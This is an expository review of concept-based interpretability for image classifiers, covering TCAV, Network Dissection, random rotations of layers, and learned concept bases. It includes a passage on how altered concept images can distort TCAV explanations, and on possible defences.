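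With a different scaling, the smooth score has the same mean as the average over many runs. Schnoor and colleagues prove that its variance is then no larger, if CAVs are normally distributed across samples. In their tests on bird photographs, smoothing hardly changed the ranking of concepts, so the choice of method seems to matter mostly for borderline concepts.

Repeated runs or smoothing can make a score more stable, but the score may still measure the wrong concept. In the photographs, some attributes are more common in certain species, so a CAV fitted to all the pictures together may partly represent species. When the researchers compared pictures with and without the attribute within each species and averaged the differences, the resulting direction could give a considerably different share of positive sensitivities.

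### Relative concept activation vectors

CAVs for related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, are often far from perpendicular. To distinguish such concepts, Kim and colleagues train the classifier on one against the other instead of against random pictures. The normal is called a relative CAV, and the projection onto it measures whether a picture is closer to brown hair or to black hair. The classifier can also separate one concept from several others combined, such as "striped" from "dotted" and "meshed". Many of their published TCAV scores use relative CAVs.

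A relative CAV makes the comparison explicit, but it also changes what a positive sensitivity means. If CAVs are differences between mean activations and are not scaled to length 1, the CAV for stripes against dots equals the CAV for stripes minus the CAV for dots, so its sensitivity is the difference between their sensitivities. If stripes have a sensitivity of −0.2 and dots −1.0, the relative sensitivity is +0.8. This counts in favour of stripes in the TCAV score, even though both textures lower the class score.

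### The caption experiment

Many of Kim and colleagues' results match common sense. Red matters for fire engines, stripes for zebras and arms for dumbbells. A method that only reflected which things appear together in photographs might give the same results, so they built a dataset for which they could independently estimate what each network relied on.

The dataset had three classes (zebra, cab and cucumber), and each picture had a caption written on it. Four networks each learned from a version of the dataset with a different amount of noise in the captions. With no noise, every picture of a cab had the word "cab" on it. With 30% noise, each caption had a 30% chance of being replaced by a random word, such as "rabbit". A network could learn to recognise the object, read the caption, or both.

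To find out whether the networks relied on the object or the caption, Kim and colleagues tested them on pictures without captions, where only a network that relied on the object should do well. They then computed TCAV scores for two concepts per class. The image concept came from pictures of the class, and the caption concept came from pictures that kept the caption but had all other pixels shuffled.

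For cabs, all four networks relied more on the image than on the caption, regardless of the noise level, and the TCAV score for the image concept was high. For cucumbers, the networks trained with noisier captions performed better without captions, and their TCAV scores for the image concept were also higher.

Removing the captions gives better evidence of what the networks use than a classifier's accuracy does, because it shows how changing the input affects their answers. The result suggests that TCAV scores can track what a network relies on when the candidate concepts are as different as a photograph and a word.

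But the experiment is small, and its ground truth is only approximate. Good performance without captions shows that the image is enough for a correct answer, but not that the network doesn't use a caption when there is one. Testing that would require pictures with misleading captions. Poor performance may also occur because pictures without captions were unfamiliar, since every training picture had one. The image concept was also almost the same as the class. It is harder to test whether stripes contribute to "zebra", because stripes appear with legs, manes and grassland, and a CAV may combine several of these.

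Kim and colleagues also showed 50 people saliency maps for two of the networks. These maps highlight the pixels that most affect a prediction. Using the maps, people identified the more important concept only 52% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. But the study did not test how well people interpret TCAV scores.

A less controlled test used a medical network that graded diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. A type of aneurysm that doctors associate with higher grades had a fairly high TCAV score for grade 1, and the network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. This score is consistent with the error, but the network could have made it for other reasons.

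### Manipulating the result

Since a few dozen pictures determine the CAV, anyone who can alter those pictures can change the explanation without touching the network. Brown and Kvinge (2022), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, showed this with an attack they call token pushing. They average the activations of 1,000 random pictures, then adjust each picture of the concept to bring its activations as close as possible to that average, changing no colour value by more than 8 on a scale of 255. The pictures still look striped to a person, but the classifier can no longer find the usual difference between them and random pictures.

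They measured the average size of the sensitivity instead of the share of positive values. The table shows the results for stripes and zebras in four layers of GoogLeNet. The last column gives the range over several attacks, each aimed at a different layer.

| Layer | Original pictures | Random noise added | After the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| mixed3a | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.17–0.37 |
| mixed3b | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.29–0.40 |
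| mixed4a | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.19–0.35 |
| mixed4b | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.18–0.44 |

The attacks lowered the sensitivity in every layer, including layers they were not aimed at. Pictures altered for GoogLeNet also lowered it in nearly all the tested layers of two other networks, one of them a vision transformer, so an attacker may not need to know which network the pictures will be used on. But the averages for GoogLeNet stayed positive, so a score that counts only signs may have changed less. Random noise had a large effect in one layer and little in the others.

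The attack can also make an irrelevant concept look important. Brown and Kvinge moved the activations of corgi pictures towards those of honeycomb textures, and corgis then appeared to matter for the class "honeycomb".

An attacker would need access to the concept pictures, but many researchers use the same few public collections, so one altered collection could affect many studies. A simple defence would be to test the classifier on concept pictures from a different source, because a "corgi" classifier that detects honeycombs should do badly on unaltered pictures of corgis. Held-out pictures from the same collection would not help if the attacker had altered those too.

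*Adversarial TCAV* (2020) proposed making CAVs more robust by adding adversarial perturbations to both the concept pictures and the random ones before recording their activations. Training on altered pictures might make CAVs less sensitive to small changes, but the proposal predates Brown and Kvinge's attack and is not evidence that the defence works against it.

An attacker can also manipulate a CAV through its counterexamples. If the CAV is the difference between two means, changing the mean of the counterexamples changes the direction as much as changing the mean of the concept pictures. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept activation vectors*, point out that the choice of counterexamples is rather arbitrary and has received little attention. They manipulated a CAV in a ResNet-18 to push the sensitivities of three classes towards signs chosen in advance. Their attack alters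 activations rather than pictures, so it represents a worst case.

The choice of counterexamples can mislead even without an attacker. Nicolson and colleagues found that this choice substantially changed the meaning of CAVs in a network that diagnoses skin cancer, and that entangled concepts made some of the TCAV results impossible to interpret. They recommend that people who use CAVs check whether the CAVs of related concepts are as similar as expected, and whether a CAV depends on where the concept appears in the picture.

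## Why look for directions when single channels may already detect concepts?

Each channel is a direction in activation space. Projecting onto the vector (1, 0, 0, …) gives the value of channel 1, so a channel with a threshold is the simplest possible concept detector, and it requires no fitting. If every concept had its own channel, there would be little reason to look for other directions. Researchers have disagreed since 2013 about how close real networks come to this.

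### Random directions

A common way to interpret a channel is to collect the pictures that activate it most and see what they have in common. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, tried the same thing with random directions. If φ(x) is the activation vector of picture x, they looked for the held-out pictures with the largest values of

φ(x) · e_i or φ(x) · v

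where e_i is the direction of channel i and v is a random direction. In a network for handwritten digits, the top pictures for one channel shared a diagonal stroke, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. The top pictures in AlexNet also looked coherent for both kinds of direction. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the natural basis, the layer's own channels, is no better than a random basis for inspecting a layer.

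They judged coherence by eye and looked only at the most extreme pictures. If a layer's vectors form separate clusters for dogs, cars and flowers, one cluster reaches further than the others in most directions, so the top pictures might all show dogs. But the pictures just below them could still be a mixture, and there may be no threshold along that direction that separates dogs from everything else.

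*Convergent Learning* (2015) compared several trained networks and found evidence that some features are in single channels and others are spread over a few. The networks shared low-dimensional subspaces but not the axes within them.

### Network Dissection

Bau and colleagues replaced judgement by eye with a score based on the whole Broden collection. They treat each channel as an attempt to outline a concept and measure how well the outline matches Broden's masks. For channel k and concept c, the steps are:

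1. Record channel k at every grid position in every picture, and find the threshold T_k that only 0.5% of these values exceed.
2. Enlarge the channel's map for each picture to the size of the label mask, interpolating between the grid values.
3. Mark every pixel where the enlarged map reaches T_k. Call the marked region M_k.
4. Compare M_k with L_c, the region labelled c, using their intersection over union (IoU):

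IoU = Σ |M_k ∩ L_c| / Σ |M_k ∪ L_c|

5. Count the channel as a detector of c if the IoU is above 0.04. If several concepts pass, keep the one with the highest IoU.

The bars stand for the number of pixels, and the sums run over all pictures that have labels of the same category as c. If a channel marks 600 pixels, wheels cover 1,000, and the two regions share 400, the union has 1,200 pixels and the IoU is 0.33. A layer's score is the number of different concepts that at least one of its channels detects, called its number of unique detectors.

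The IoU threshold of 0.04 is lenient. Suppose a channel marks 0.5% of the total area and wheels cover 1%. Marking pixels at random would give an IoU of about 0.003, well below the threshold. But the channel can reach 0.04 with only 12% of its marked area on wheels, while missing 94% of the wheel area. Bau and colleagues found that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not how the networks ranked.

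Network Dissection also asked people to judge its labels. For AlexNet's last convolutional layer, people had already agreed on a description for 194 of the 256 channels. Raters accepted 71% of Network Dissection's labels for these channels and 91% of the descriptions written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. But the raters saw only the 15 pictures that activated each channel most, so this check doesn't show how the channels respond to ordinary pictures.

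### Rotating the layer

A random rotation of the layer should leave about as many detectors as before if meaningful directions are everywhere, as Szegedy's result suggests, but fewer if training aligns concepts with channels. Bau and colleagues tested this on the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on 205 scene categories. They filled a 256 × 256 matrix with normally distributed random numbers and used the Gram–Schmidt procedure to turn it into a rotation Q, so that every rotation was equally likely. They then replaced each activation vector x with Qx and scored the 256 new coordinates the same way as the originals.

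The new coordinates had 80% fewer unique detectors. Partial rotations had a smaller effect, which grew with the amount of rotation. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other AlexNets, one trained on Places365 and one on ImageNet. The number of detectors fell in both.

This is compatible with rotation preserving linear separability. Suppose "lamp" lines up with one channel, so that its normal has a single 1 and 255 zeros. After a random rotation, the normal has 256 nonzero entries with a typical size of 1/√256, or 1/16. A probe can still recover "lamp" by combining all the new coordinates, but each coordinate contains only a small part of the lamp signal, mixed with parts of the other original channels.

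A network can also learn from the rotated coordinates. Zhou, Bau and colleagues froze the convolutional layers of an AlexNet with 50.3% accuracy on Places365 and retrained the layers above them from scratch. After retraining, accuracy was 51.9% with the original coordinates and 51.7% with the rotated ones.

They also compared the best channel with the best coordinate after rotation for each of five concepts. For heads, the top pictures of the rotated coordinate looked highly consistent, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than the channel's. This may explain why random directions had looked so good, since even a poor detector can have a few coherent top pictures.

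The rotation experiment shows that the natural basis is better than a random one, but another rotation might line up more concepts with single coordinates, and later researchers have tried to learn one. Training also doesn't always align concepts with channels to the same degree. Adding batch normalisation to AlexNet changed its accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5% but greatly reduced the number of detectors. Zhou, Bau and colleagues suspect that normalising the activations makes it easier for a network to rotate its axes during training.

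### Why ReLU can favour the natural basis

In a network without activation functions, no basis would be special, because the next layer could undo any rotation. A ReLU breaks this symmetry because it acts on each channel separately. For example, it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). But if we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, the ReLU leaves the result, (1.41, 0), unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0).

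Bau and colleagues rotated the layer's output, after the ReLU. The layers above can undo that rotation, but they generally can't undo one made before the ReLU. The natural basis is therefore special because of how a layer computes its output, not because of what the next layer can compute from it.

One reason for concepts to line up with channels is that a ReLU can remove weak evidence. If "wheel" has its own channel, the layer can subtract a constant from it so that faint, wheel-like patterns give zero. The same subtraction would affect other concepts if they shared the channel. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls a basis privileged when features have an incentive to align with it, but notes that they often don't align.

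Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, tested whether the activation function determines which axes a network's activations favour. He trained small autoencoders, networks that compress a picture and then reconstruct it, with activation functions that act along chosen vectors instead of the channels. One network had 24 channels and applied tanh, a smooth curve that levels off at −1 and 1, along 48 vectors. To find where the activations pointed, Bird swept a narrow cone through the space and counted the activation vectors inside it. After training, the activations clustered around the chosen vectors or their opposites, not around the channels. He had removed other likely causes, such as normalisation, so this is good evidence that the activation function can determine the preferred axes. But the networks were small, and activations can cluster around an axis that doesn't match any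 concept people have a name for.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove a related result about pairs of networks. Suppose a linear map, possibly with added constants, converts one network's activations into the other's, both just before a ReLU and just before the next one. As an input changes steadily, a ReLU's output bends at the point where its channel crosses zero. The map can't remove this bend, so both networks must bend in the same places. Every channel whose bend affects the next layer must then match a channel in the other network, apart from its scale. The matching share is at least

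m / d

where d is the number of channels in the first network's layer and m is the smallest number of such channels with which a network of that design can solve the task. If a task needs at least 200 of 256 channels, at least 78% must match. The theorem explains why axes might not be arbitrary, but its assumption of an exact map is strong (a second version allows for small errors), and it doesn't imply that the axes correspond to human concepts.

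### How many channels does a concept need?

Broden has far more concepts than AlexNet's last convolutional layer has channels, so most concepts can't have their own channel. Fong and Vedaldi measured how much is lost by using only one channel per concept. They compared the best single channel for each concept with a learned weighted combination of all the channels, mostly in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. They chose the channel and learned the weights on training images, then compared the two methods on separate images.

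In the segmentation task, the aim was to outline the concept. Fong and Vedaldi used the same 0.5% threshold as Network Dissection, but applied it before enlarging the maps. Each channel then counts as either on or off at a given position, and the combination marks the position when

Σ w_k × [channel k is on] > 0

The classification task was to decide whether a picture contained the concept, using a weighted sum of the pooled channels. The table gives the share of concepts for which the weighted sum did at least as well as the best single channel.

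| AlexNet layer | Segmentation | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.6% | 87.8% |
| 2 | 86.8% | 90.2% |
| 3 | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| 4 | 82.3% | 87.9% |
| 5 | 75.7% | 88.1% |

Most of the exceptions had too few training pictures or were very small objects. The combination failed at classification in layer 5 for 133 concepts, and 103 of these had at most 20 positive training pictures. The combination probably overfitted, so these failures aren't good evidence that one channel was enough.

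For segmentation, combining channels raised the average score by a factor of two to four in networks trained on labels and five to six in networks trained without them. Even the scores for colours rose by a factor of up to four. But the fixed threshold puts single channels at a disadvantage. Broden's eleven colour names divide up all the pixels, so a colour covers about 9% of the area on average. A channel that is on for 0.5% of positions could then have an IoU of at most about 0.055, even if it never marked the wrong colour. A combination can cover more by using many channels. The classification task doesn't have this problem, and combinations usually did better there too, so the threshold can't explain the whole advantage.

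The number of channels needed also depends on the task. In layer 5, segmentation was best with about 8 channels for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. The high number for colours may partly reflect the limited area that each channel can mark. For classification, scenes needed about 15 channels, and most categories stopped improving by 50 channels. A typical concept therefore uses several of the 256 channels, but far from all of them.

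These combinations often build on channels that already work fairly well. From layer 3 upwards, for about 80% of concepts, a channel's own IoU was significantly correlated with its positive weight in the combination. But single channels were unreliable from picture to picture. For many pictures of dogs, the best "dog" channel had an IoU of zero, often because it never reached its threshold.

Channels also respond to more than one concept. One channel in layer 5 responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, although these might be described as a single concept, "torso of a grazing animal". In layer 1, about 15% of channels were each the best choice for segmenting at least 20 concepts. Some channels respond to several apparently unrelated things, and *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) gives this as one of the main reasons for preferring directions to single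 neurons.

A learned combination can still match its label poorly. Fong and Vedaldi found that the segmentation directions for "wheel" and "bicycle" had a cosine similarity of 0.86, so the "wheel" direction may partly detect bicycles. A channel that matches a concept well also may not matter much to the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites studies from 2018 and 2026 as evidence that a channel's selectivity poorly predicts its importance for the task.

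### Channels in more recent tests

If the axes are special, networks trained separately might end up with similar axes. Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, trained pairs of networks on ImageNet from different random starting weights. They paired each channel in one network with a channel in the other and measured how well the paired channels' activations correlated. They then randomly rotated one network's layer and paired the channels again. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the convolutional layers.

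| Network | Original channels | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.20–0.72 | 0.15–0.58 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.23–0.79 | 0.14–0.74 |
| VGG16 | 0.29–0.75 | 0.18–0.60 |
| VGG19 | 0.29–0.80 | 0.17–0.56 |

Rotation almost always lowered the score, so these networks share some of their axes. But scores were higher when Kapoor and colleagues allowed any rotation between the two networks instead of only pairing channels. This means that much of what the networks have in common is in directions that don't line up with single channels.

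Earlier results also suggest that axes match only partly across networks. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) found that axes aligned better than chance, even between networks of different designs. But *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (Brown, Vyas and Bansal, 2023) found that even wide networks don't converge to a unique basis. The axes became more similar when the networks had identical, frozen early layers.

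It is less clear whether the task makes networks similar, as Yamins and Nayebi's theory suggests. Kapoor and colleagues found that nearly all the similarity between networks appeared during the first pass through the training data, well before accuracy levelled off. They attribute the similarity mainly to the images and the network's design. But their similarity measure ignores rotation, so this result doesn't show when individual channels line up.

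In vision transformers, however, rotation made no significant difference to the scores when Kapoor and colleagues compared the summary tokens of separately trained models at each layer. This fits the explanation based on activation functions. A ResNet block applies a ReLU after adding its correction to the previous block's output, whereas a standard transformer block passes the sum on without one. Channels might still be special in the hidden layers of the feedforward networks, which do apply an activation function to each channel, but the experiment didn't cover these.

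Each transformer could also have its own meaningful channels, but there is no clear reason to expect them in the vectors that pass between blocks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats single neurons as possible concept detectors only where the basis is privileged. Elsewhere, one has to look for directions from the start. Even in convolutional networks, where a single channel can be a useful first guess, a combination of several usually detects the concept better.

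## How are concept directions assembled into a basis?

A concept basis is a set of concept directions used as coordinates for a layer, so that a vector in that layer can be written as a sum of named parts. Detectors trained one at a time don't show how concepts combine in a prediction. If the directions for "wall" and "sofa" overlap, their separate scores for "living room" count some of the same evidence twice. Researchers have built concept bases from labelled concepts and searched for them without labels.

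### Writing a class as a sum of concepts

Zhou and colleagues' method, Interpretable Basis Decomposition, explains the weight vector w_k that the network's last layer uses to score class k.

They begin with the 660 detectors for Broden's objects and parts, which they trained on the vectors at single grid positions. The length of a detector's weight vector w_c depends on accidents of its training, so they centre it and scale it to length 1:

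q_c = (w_c − w̄_c) / ‖w_c − w̄_c‖

where w̄_c is the mean. Centring can change a vector's direction as well as its length, so q_c may differ slightly from the normal of the detector's hyperplane. The detector's threshold plays no further part.

They then approximate the class weights by a weighted sum of concept vectors:

w_k = s₁q₁ + s₂q₂ + … + s_n q_n + r

where r is the residual, the part of w_k that the chosen concepts leave over. The search is greedy. At each step it tries every remaining concept, refits all the coefficients, and keeps the concept that leaves the shortest residual. The coefficients have to be positive, because "not a bed" is harder to understand as a reason than "sofa", and the list of concepts has to be short.

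Suppose a layer has three channels and "living room" has the weights (3, 2, 2). The dictionary contains "wall" at (0.6, 0.8, 0) and "sofa" at (1, 0, 0).

| Concepts in the sum | Coefficient of wall | Coefficient of sofa | Length of r |
|---|---|---|---|
| wall | 3.4 | – | 2.33 |
| wall and sofa | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.00 |

The search picks "wall" first, because "sofa" alone would leave a residual of length 2.83. Adding "sofa" lowers the coefficient of "wall" from 3.4 to 2.5, since the two directions overlap. A coefficient therefore depends on which other concepts are in the sum, as well as on how walls relate to living rooms.

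The class score splits in the same way. For a picture with pooled activations a,

w_k · a + b_k = s₁(q₁ · a) + … + s_n(q_n · a) + r · a + b_k

where b_k is the class's constant. If a is (2, 1, 1), the score without the constant is 10, of which "wall" contributes 5, "sofa" 3 and the residual 2.

Because pooling averages over positions, each contribution is also the average of a heatmap whose value at a position with activation vector x is s_i(q_i · x). All the heatmaps, including the residual's, add up to the class activation map, an older kind of explanation that shows where the evidence for a class is but not what that evidence is.

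AlexNet and VGG16 have several layers above the last convolutional layer, so they have no single w_k for that layer. For these networks, Zhou and colleagues instead average the gradient of the class score over positions and decompose the result. The gradient varies between pictures, so each picture gets its own set of concepts. The contributions also no longer add up exactly to the score.

### What the residual means

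In Zhou and colleagues' main example, a network classifies a picture as a living room. "Wall" contributes 24.8% of the score, "sofa" 9.3% and "table" 6.25%, while the residual contributes 40.2%. The remaining 19% or so comes from smaller concepts. For a picture of a topiary garden, the list is nearly complete at seven concepts:

| Part of the score | Contribution |
|---|---|
| hedge | 20.99% |
| palm | 7.57% |
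| tail | 6.60% |
| brush | 5.72% |
| sculpture | 5.17% |
| sheep | 4.53% |
| flower | 3.44% |
| residual | 45.97% |

These residuals are smaller than usual. With ResNet-50, the residual averaged 65.9% over scene predictions, which Zhou and colleagues interpret to mean that most of the network's behaviour lies outside the explained concepts.

The residual may come partly from things that people could name but Broden doesn't label, and partly from patterns that match no human concept. Zhou and colleagues note that even a vast dictionary might not remove it. The method's restrictions also add to it. For example, the method can't give "bed" a negative coefficient, so if a bed is evidence against "living room", that evidence probably ends up in the residual.

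A small residual would be weak evidence by itself, though. ResNet-18 has 512 channels in its last layer, and 660 directions probably span all or nearly all of that space. Without the limits on signs and on how many directions are used, they could reproduce almost any weight vector, even a random one. ResNet-50 has 2,048 channels, so the ten best of 660 random directions would account for only about 3% of the squared length of w_k. The concepts found for ResNet-50 are therefore unlikely to be accidental matches, even if they explain less than half of the score.

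The percentages also depend on the picture. In the three-channel example, changing a from (2, 1, 1) to (2, 1, 6) raises the residual's share from 20% to 60%, although the class's decomposition stays the same. Like the sensitivities in TCAV, the percentages also depend on an arbitrary reference point, since adding the same vector to every class's weights changes the percentages but not the predictions. Decomposing w_k − w_j would avoid this and show why the network predicted "living room" rather than "bedroom". In their 2025 paper, Doumanoglou and colleagues use a different reference point, an artificial set of activations for which the network does not favor any class. They divide the difference between the two scores into concept contributions, which may be negative, and a residual.

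Still, the named parts can suggest where a network goes wrong. VGG16 correctly recognised a crosswalk with a contribution from "airplane" and a market with one from "sofa", so it may have been right for the wrong reasons. Another picture showed a table covered with playing cards in a recreation room. ResNet-18 classified it as "art school", with contributions from "hand", "paper" and "drawing", and VGG16 classified it as "cafeteria", with contributions from "table", "chair" and "map".

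But an explanation can mislead if its labels are wrong. The "airplane" direction may also respond to something that crosswalks and airports have in common, such as painted lines on asphalt. In that case, the direction would be misnamed, but VGG16's evidence would still be sensible.

### How people rated the explanations

In their first experiment, Zhou and colleagues showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, two explanations of the same prediction by the same network. The workers rated which was more reasonable on a five-point scale. At least 40 workers made 200 comparisons for each network and pair of methods. On average, they preferred Interpretable Basis Decomposition to two kinds of single heatmap and to a version that used the network's own channels as the basis, with labels from Network Dissection.

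This shows that the explanations are plausible, not that they are accurate. Explaining "locker room" by lockers and benches sounds reasonable whether or not the network relies on them. The workers also saw at most four heatmaps per explanation, so they could not take into account how much of the score the heatmaps left out.

The second experiment compared workers' judgments with an independent standard, the relative quality of the networks. Workers saw two networks' explanations for the same answer and judged which network was more reasonable. With Interpretable Basis Decomposition, they tended to choose ResNet-50 over AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet-18, even though they saw only one picture at a time. When the other network was a mirror-image copy of ResNet-50, they mostly rated the two as equal, as they should. The method did better than class activation maps at this task, but only about as well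 as gradient-based heatmaps, or marginally better. Naming the concepts may therefore add little to people's ability to tell a better network from a worse one.

### Finding a basis without labels

Labelling every pixel of thousands of pictures takes a lot of work, and labelled street scenes are of little use for a network that analyzes X-rays. In *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations*, Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas (2023) looked for a basis without using labels.

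Doumanoglou and colleagues search for a rotation of the layer in which each position activates few detectors, because they expect a good basis to have this property. If a basis had detectors for "car", "plane", "sky", "red" and "white", a patch from a red car would activate only "car" and "red". With hundreds of detectors, nearly all would be off for any given patch.

Detector i has a direction w_i, a threshold b_i and a margin M_i, and its output for the vector x at one position is

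y_i = σ((w_i · x − b_i) / M_i)

where σ is the sigmoid function, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at the threshold. The directions have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, and there are as many of them as channels. The search begins with the layer's own channels and adjusts the detectors to minimise a weighted sum of four losses.

The sparsity loss first divides the outputs at a position by their sum, q_i = y_i / Σ_j y_j, and then computes their entropy:

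L = −Σ_i q_i log₂ q_i

averaged over all positions. The entropy is 0 if only one detector is on and log₂ n if n detectors are equally active.

The division by the sum leaves a loophole, because a position where every output is low can have the same entropy as one where a single detector is clearly on. The maximum activation loss, −Σ_i q_i log₂ y_i, closes it by requiring the strongest outputs to be near 1. With three detectors:

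| Outputs | Sparsity loss | Maximum activation loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.098, 0.001, 0.001 | 0.16 | 3.48 |
| 0.98, 0.98, 0.98 | 1.58 | 0.03 |

Only the first row scores well on both.

One detector could still cover every position while the others stayed off. The inactive classifier loss prevents this by penalising any detector that is on at too few positions. With 512 detectors and a typical setting, the minimum is about 0.18% of positions. In tests without this loss, the detectors were clearly worse overall than the layer's own channels.

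Finally, the maximum margin loss favours large values of M, which make the sigmoid less steep. The outputs can then be close to 0 or 1 only if the activation vectors are far from the hyperplane, so this loss favours boundaries that run through empty space.

None of the four losses uses labels, but the method assumes the network has already made concepts linearly separable. If no hyperplane separates the car patches from the rest, no rotation can produce a good "car" detector. If such hyperplanes exist for many concepts, the detectors for those concepts will give sparse outputs, and the search may find those detectors.

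The reverse inference, from sparse outputs to concepts, is weaker. Sparse outputs show that groups of activation vectors lie beyond certain hyperplanes, but the groups may not match anything people have a name for. The sparsity loss also favours combined concepts. A patch that activates both "red" and "car" has an entropy of 1 bit, and a single "red car" detector would reduce this to 0.

### Scoring a basis

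To name the directions afterwards, Doumanoglou and colleagues give each detector the Broden label with the highest intersection over union (IoU), as in Network Dissection. They choose the label on one part of Broden and measure the IoU on another. Instead of counting the detectors above a fixed IoU, they average over all thresholds ξ between 0 and 1:

S¹ = ∫₀¹ (number of detectors with IoU ≥ ξ) dξ
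S² = ∫₀¹ (number of different labels with IoU ≥ ξ) dξ

S¹ is the sum of all the detectors' IoUs, because a detector with an IoU of 0.3 counts for every ξ up to 0.3 and so adds 0.3. S² is the same sum but includes only the best detector for each label. If two "sky" detectors have IoUs of 0.4 and 0.3 and a "wheel" detector has 0.2, S¹ is 0.9 and S² is 0.6.

In ResNet-18, the unsupervised basis beat the natural basis on both scores. In VGG16, it was better on S¹ but about equal on S².

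Doumanoglou and colleagues also compared their unsupervised basis with a supervised basis of 660 directions, trained by Zhou and colleagues' method. This comparison counted only objects and parts. The unsupervised basis had a clearly higher S¹ and the supervised one a clearly higher S², especially in ResNet-18. The supervised basis has the same value for both scores because each of its labels occurs once, while an unsupervised basis may have several detectors for one label. Doumanoglou and colleagues suggest that some concepts may need more than one direction.

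The supervised method also has to outline all 660 concepts, including rare and tiny ones, while the unsupervised method can find whichever concepts are easiest and label them afterwards. The supervised detectors' thresholds may also make them mark too large an area, because most concepts are much rarer in real pictures than in Zhou and colleagues' training sets. This would lower the IoU even if the direction is good. The result for S¹ is therefore not strong evidence that labels lead to worse directions.

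### Adding the network's predictions

The 2023 method uses only the arrangement of activations, so it may find directions that make no difference to the network's answers. *Concept Basis Extraction for Latent Space Interpretation of Image Classifiers* (Doumanoglou, Zarpalas and Driessens, 2024) adds a loss that ties the directions to those answers. Wherever a detector is on, the method moves the activation vector back along the detector's direction until it reaches the detector's hyperplane. If the directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), both with a threshold of 1, the vector (3, 0.5) becomes roughly (1, 0.5). The method does this at every position and passes the result through the rest of the network. The loss is lowest when the network then assigns every class the same probability, as expected if the detectors had captured all the evidence it uses.

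They tested this on three networks, including a ResNet-50 trained to recognise actions in video clips.

| Network | Score | Natural basis | 2023 method | With the new loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | S¹ | 35.5 | 60.9 | 69.4 |
| ResNet-18 | S² | 18.3 | 28.4 | 31.5 |
| VGG16 | S¹ | 34.7 | 47.6 | 49.0 |
| VGG16 | S² | 11.9 | 11.7 | 12.1 |
| ResNet-50 | S¹ | 90.8 | 124.7 | 131.7 |
| ResNet-50 | S² | 16.2 | 18.5 | 26.9 |

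Dividing S¹ by the number of detectors gives their average IoU. In ResNet-18, this average rises from 0.07 in the natural basis to 0.12 and then 0.14, so even the best basis outlines its concepts only roughly.

The 2023 method seems to have improved the detectors without increasing the number of concepts they detect. In ResNet-18, the natural basis and the unsupervised basis each had 201 different labels that passed Network Dissection's threshold of 0.04. The new loss raised this number to 221.

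Doumanoglou and colleagues used Broden's labels to tune the loss weights for ResNet-18 and VGG16, so those results aren't fully unsupervised. For ResNet-50, they reused the ResNet-18 weights without further tuning. ResNet-50 still had the largest gain, a 45.8% increase in S², which suggests that the improvement doesn't depend on tuning for each network.

The new loss also changed what the detectors respond to. In ResNet-18, which classifies scenes, scene detectors rose from 117 to 258, while object detectors fell from 248 to 174. In the action network, action detectors rose from 140 to 1,082, more than half the basis. Doumanoglou and colleagues reasonably see this as a sign that the basis fits the network's task better. But this shift may make the basis less useful as an explanation, because learning that a network answered "kitchen" based on something kitchen-like is less informative than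 learning that it relied on a stove.

They also introduced a third score, S³, for how exclusively each detector matches its own label, where 0 is ideal. In ResNet-18 it fell from 0.0272 in the natural basis to 0.0259 and 0.0256. These differences are hard to interpret, since detectors that matched nothing would score about 0.029 with Broden's 1,197 concepts. Most of the score reflects how well the detectors match their own labels, which S¹ already measures.

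### Should the directions be perpendicular?

In a basis of perpendicular directions, each coefficient is a simple projection and doesn't change when other concepts are added to the sum. Doumanoglou and colleagues also argue that the normals of independent concepts, such as "car" and "red", should be perpendicular, so that moving an activation vector towards one doesn't move it towards the other.

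For concepts that exclude each other, such as "car" and "tree", a perpendicular basis is almost as good as the best possible arrangement. Angles above 90 degrees might suit these concepts better, but many directions can't all be much more than 90 degrees apart. The best arrangement of 512 directions is the simplex that class means approach in neural collapse, and its angles are only 90.1 degrees.

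Doumanoglou and colleagues measured the angles between all pairs of the 660 normals to see whether supervised directions are perpendicular without being forced to be. These can be compared with the angles between random directions, which Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013) worked out in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*. In p dimensions, random angles are spread around 90 degrees with a standard deviation of about 1/√(p − 2) radians, or 2.5 degrees for 512 dimensions. The smallest and largest values in the last row are approximations from the same theory.

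| 660 directions in 512 dimensions | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 85.67° | 3.77° | 45.5° | 99.5° |
| VGG16 | 88.23° | 2.84° | 57.71° | 100.0° |
| Random | 90° | 2.5° | about 79° | about 101° |

Doumanoglou and colleagues conclude that the supervised bases are approximately orthogonal, which supports their view that interpretable bases should be orthogonal. But in so many dimensions, almost any two unrelated directions are nearly orthogonal, and random directions would be even closer to orthogonal than these bases are. The averages are therefore weak evidence that the network has disentangled its concepts.

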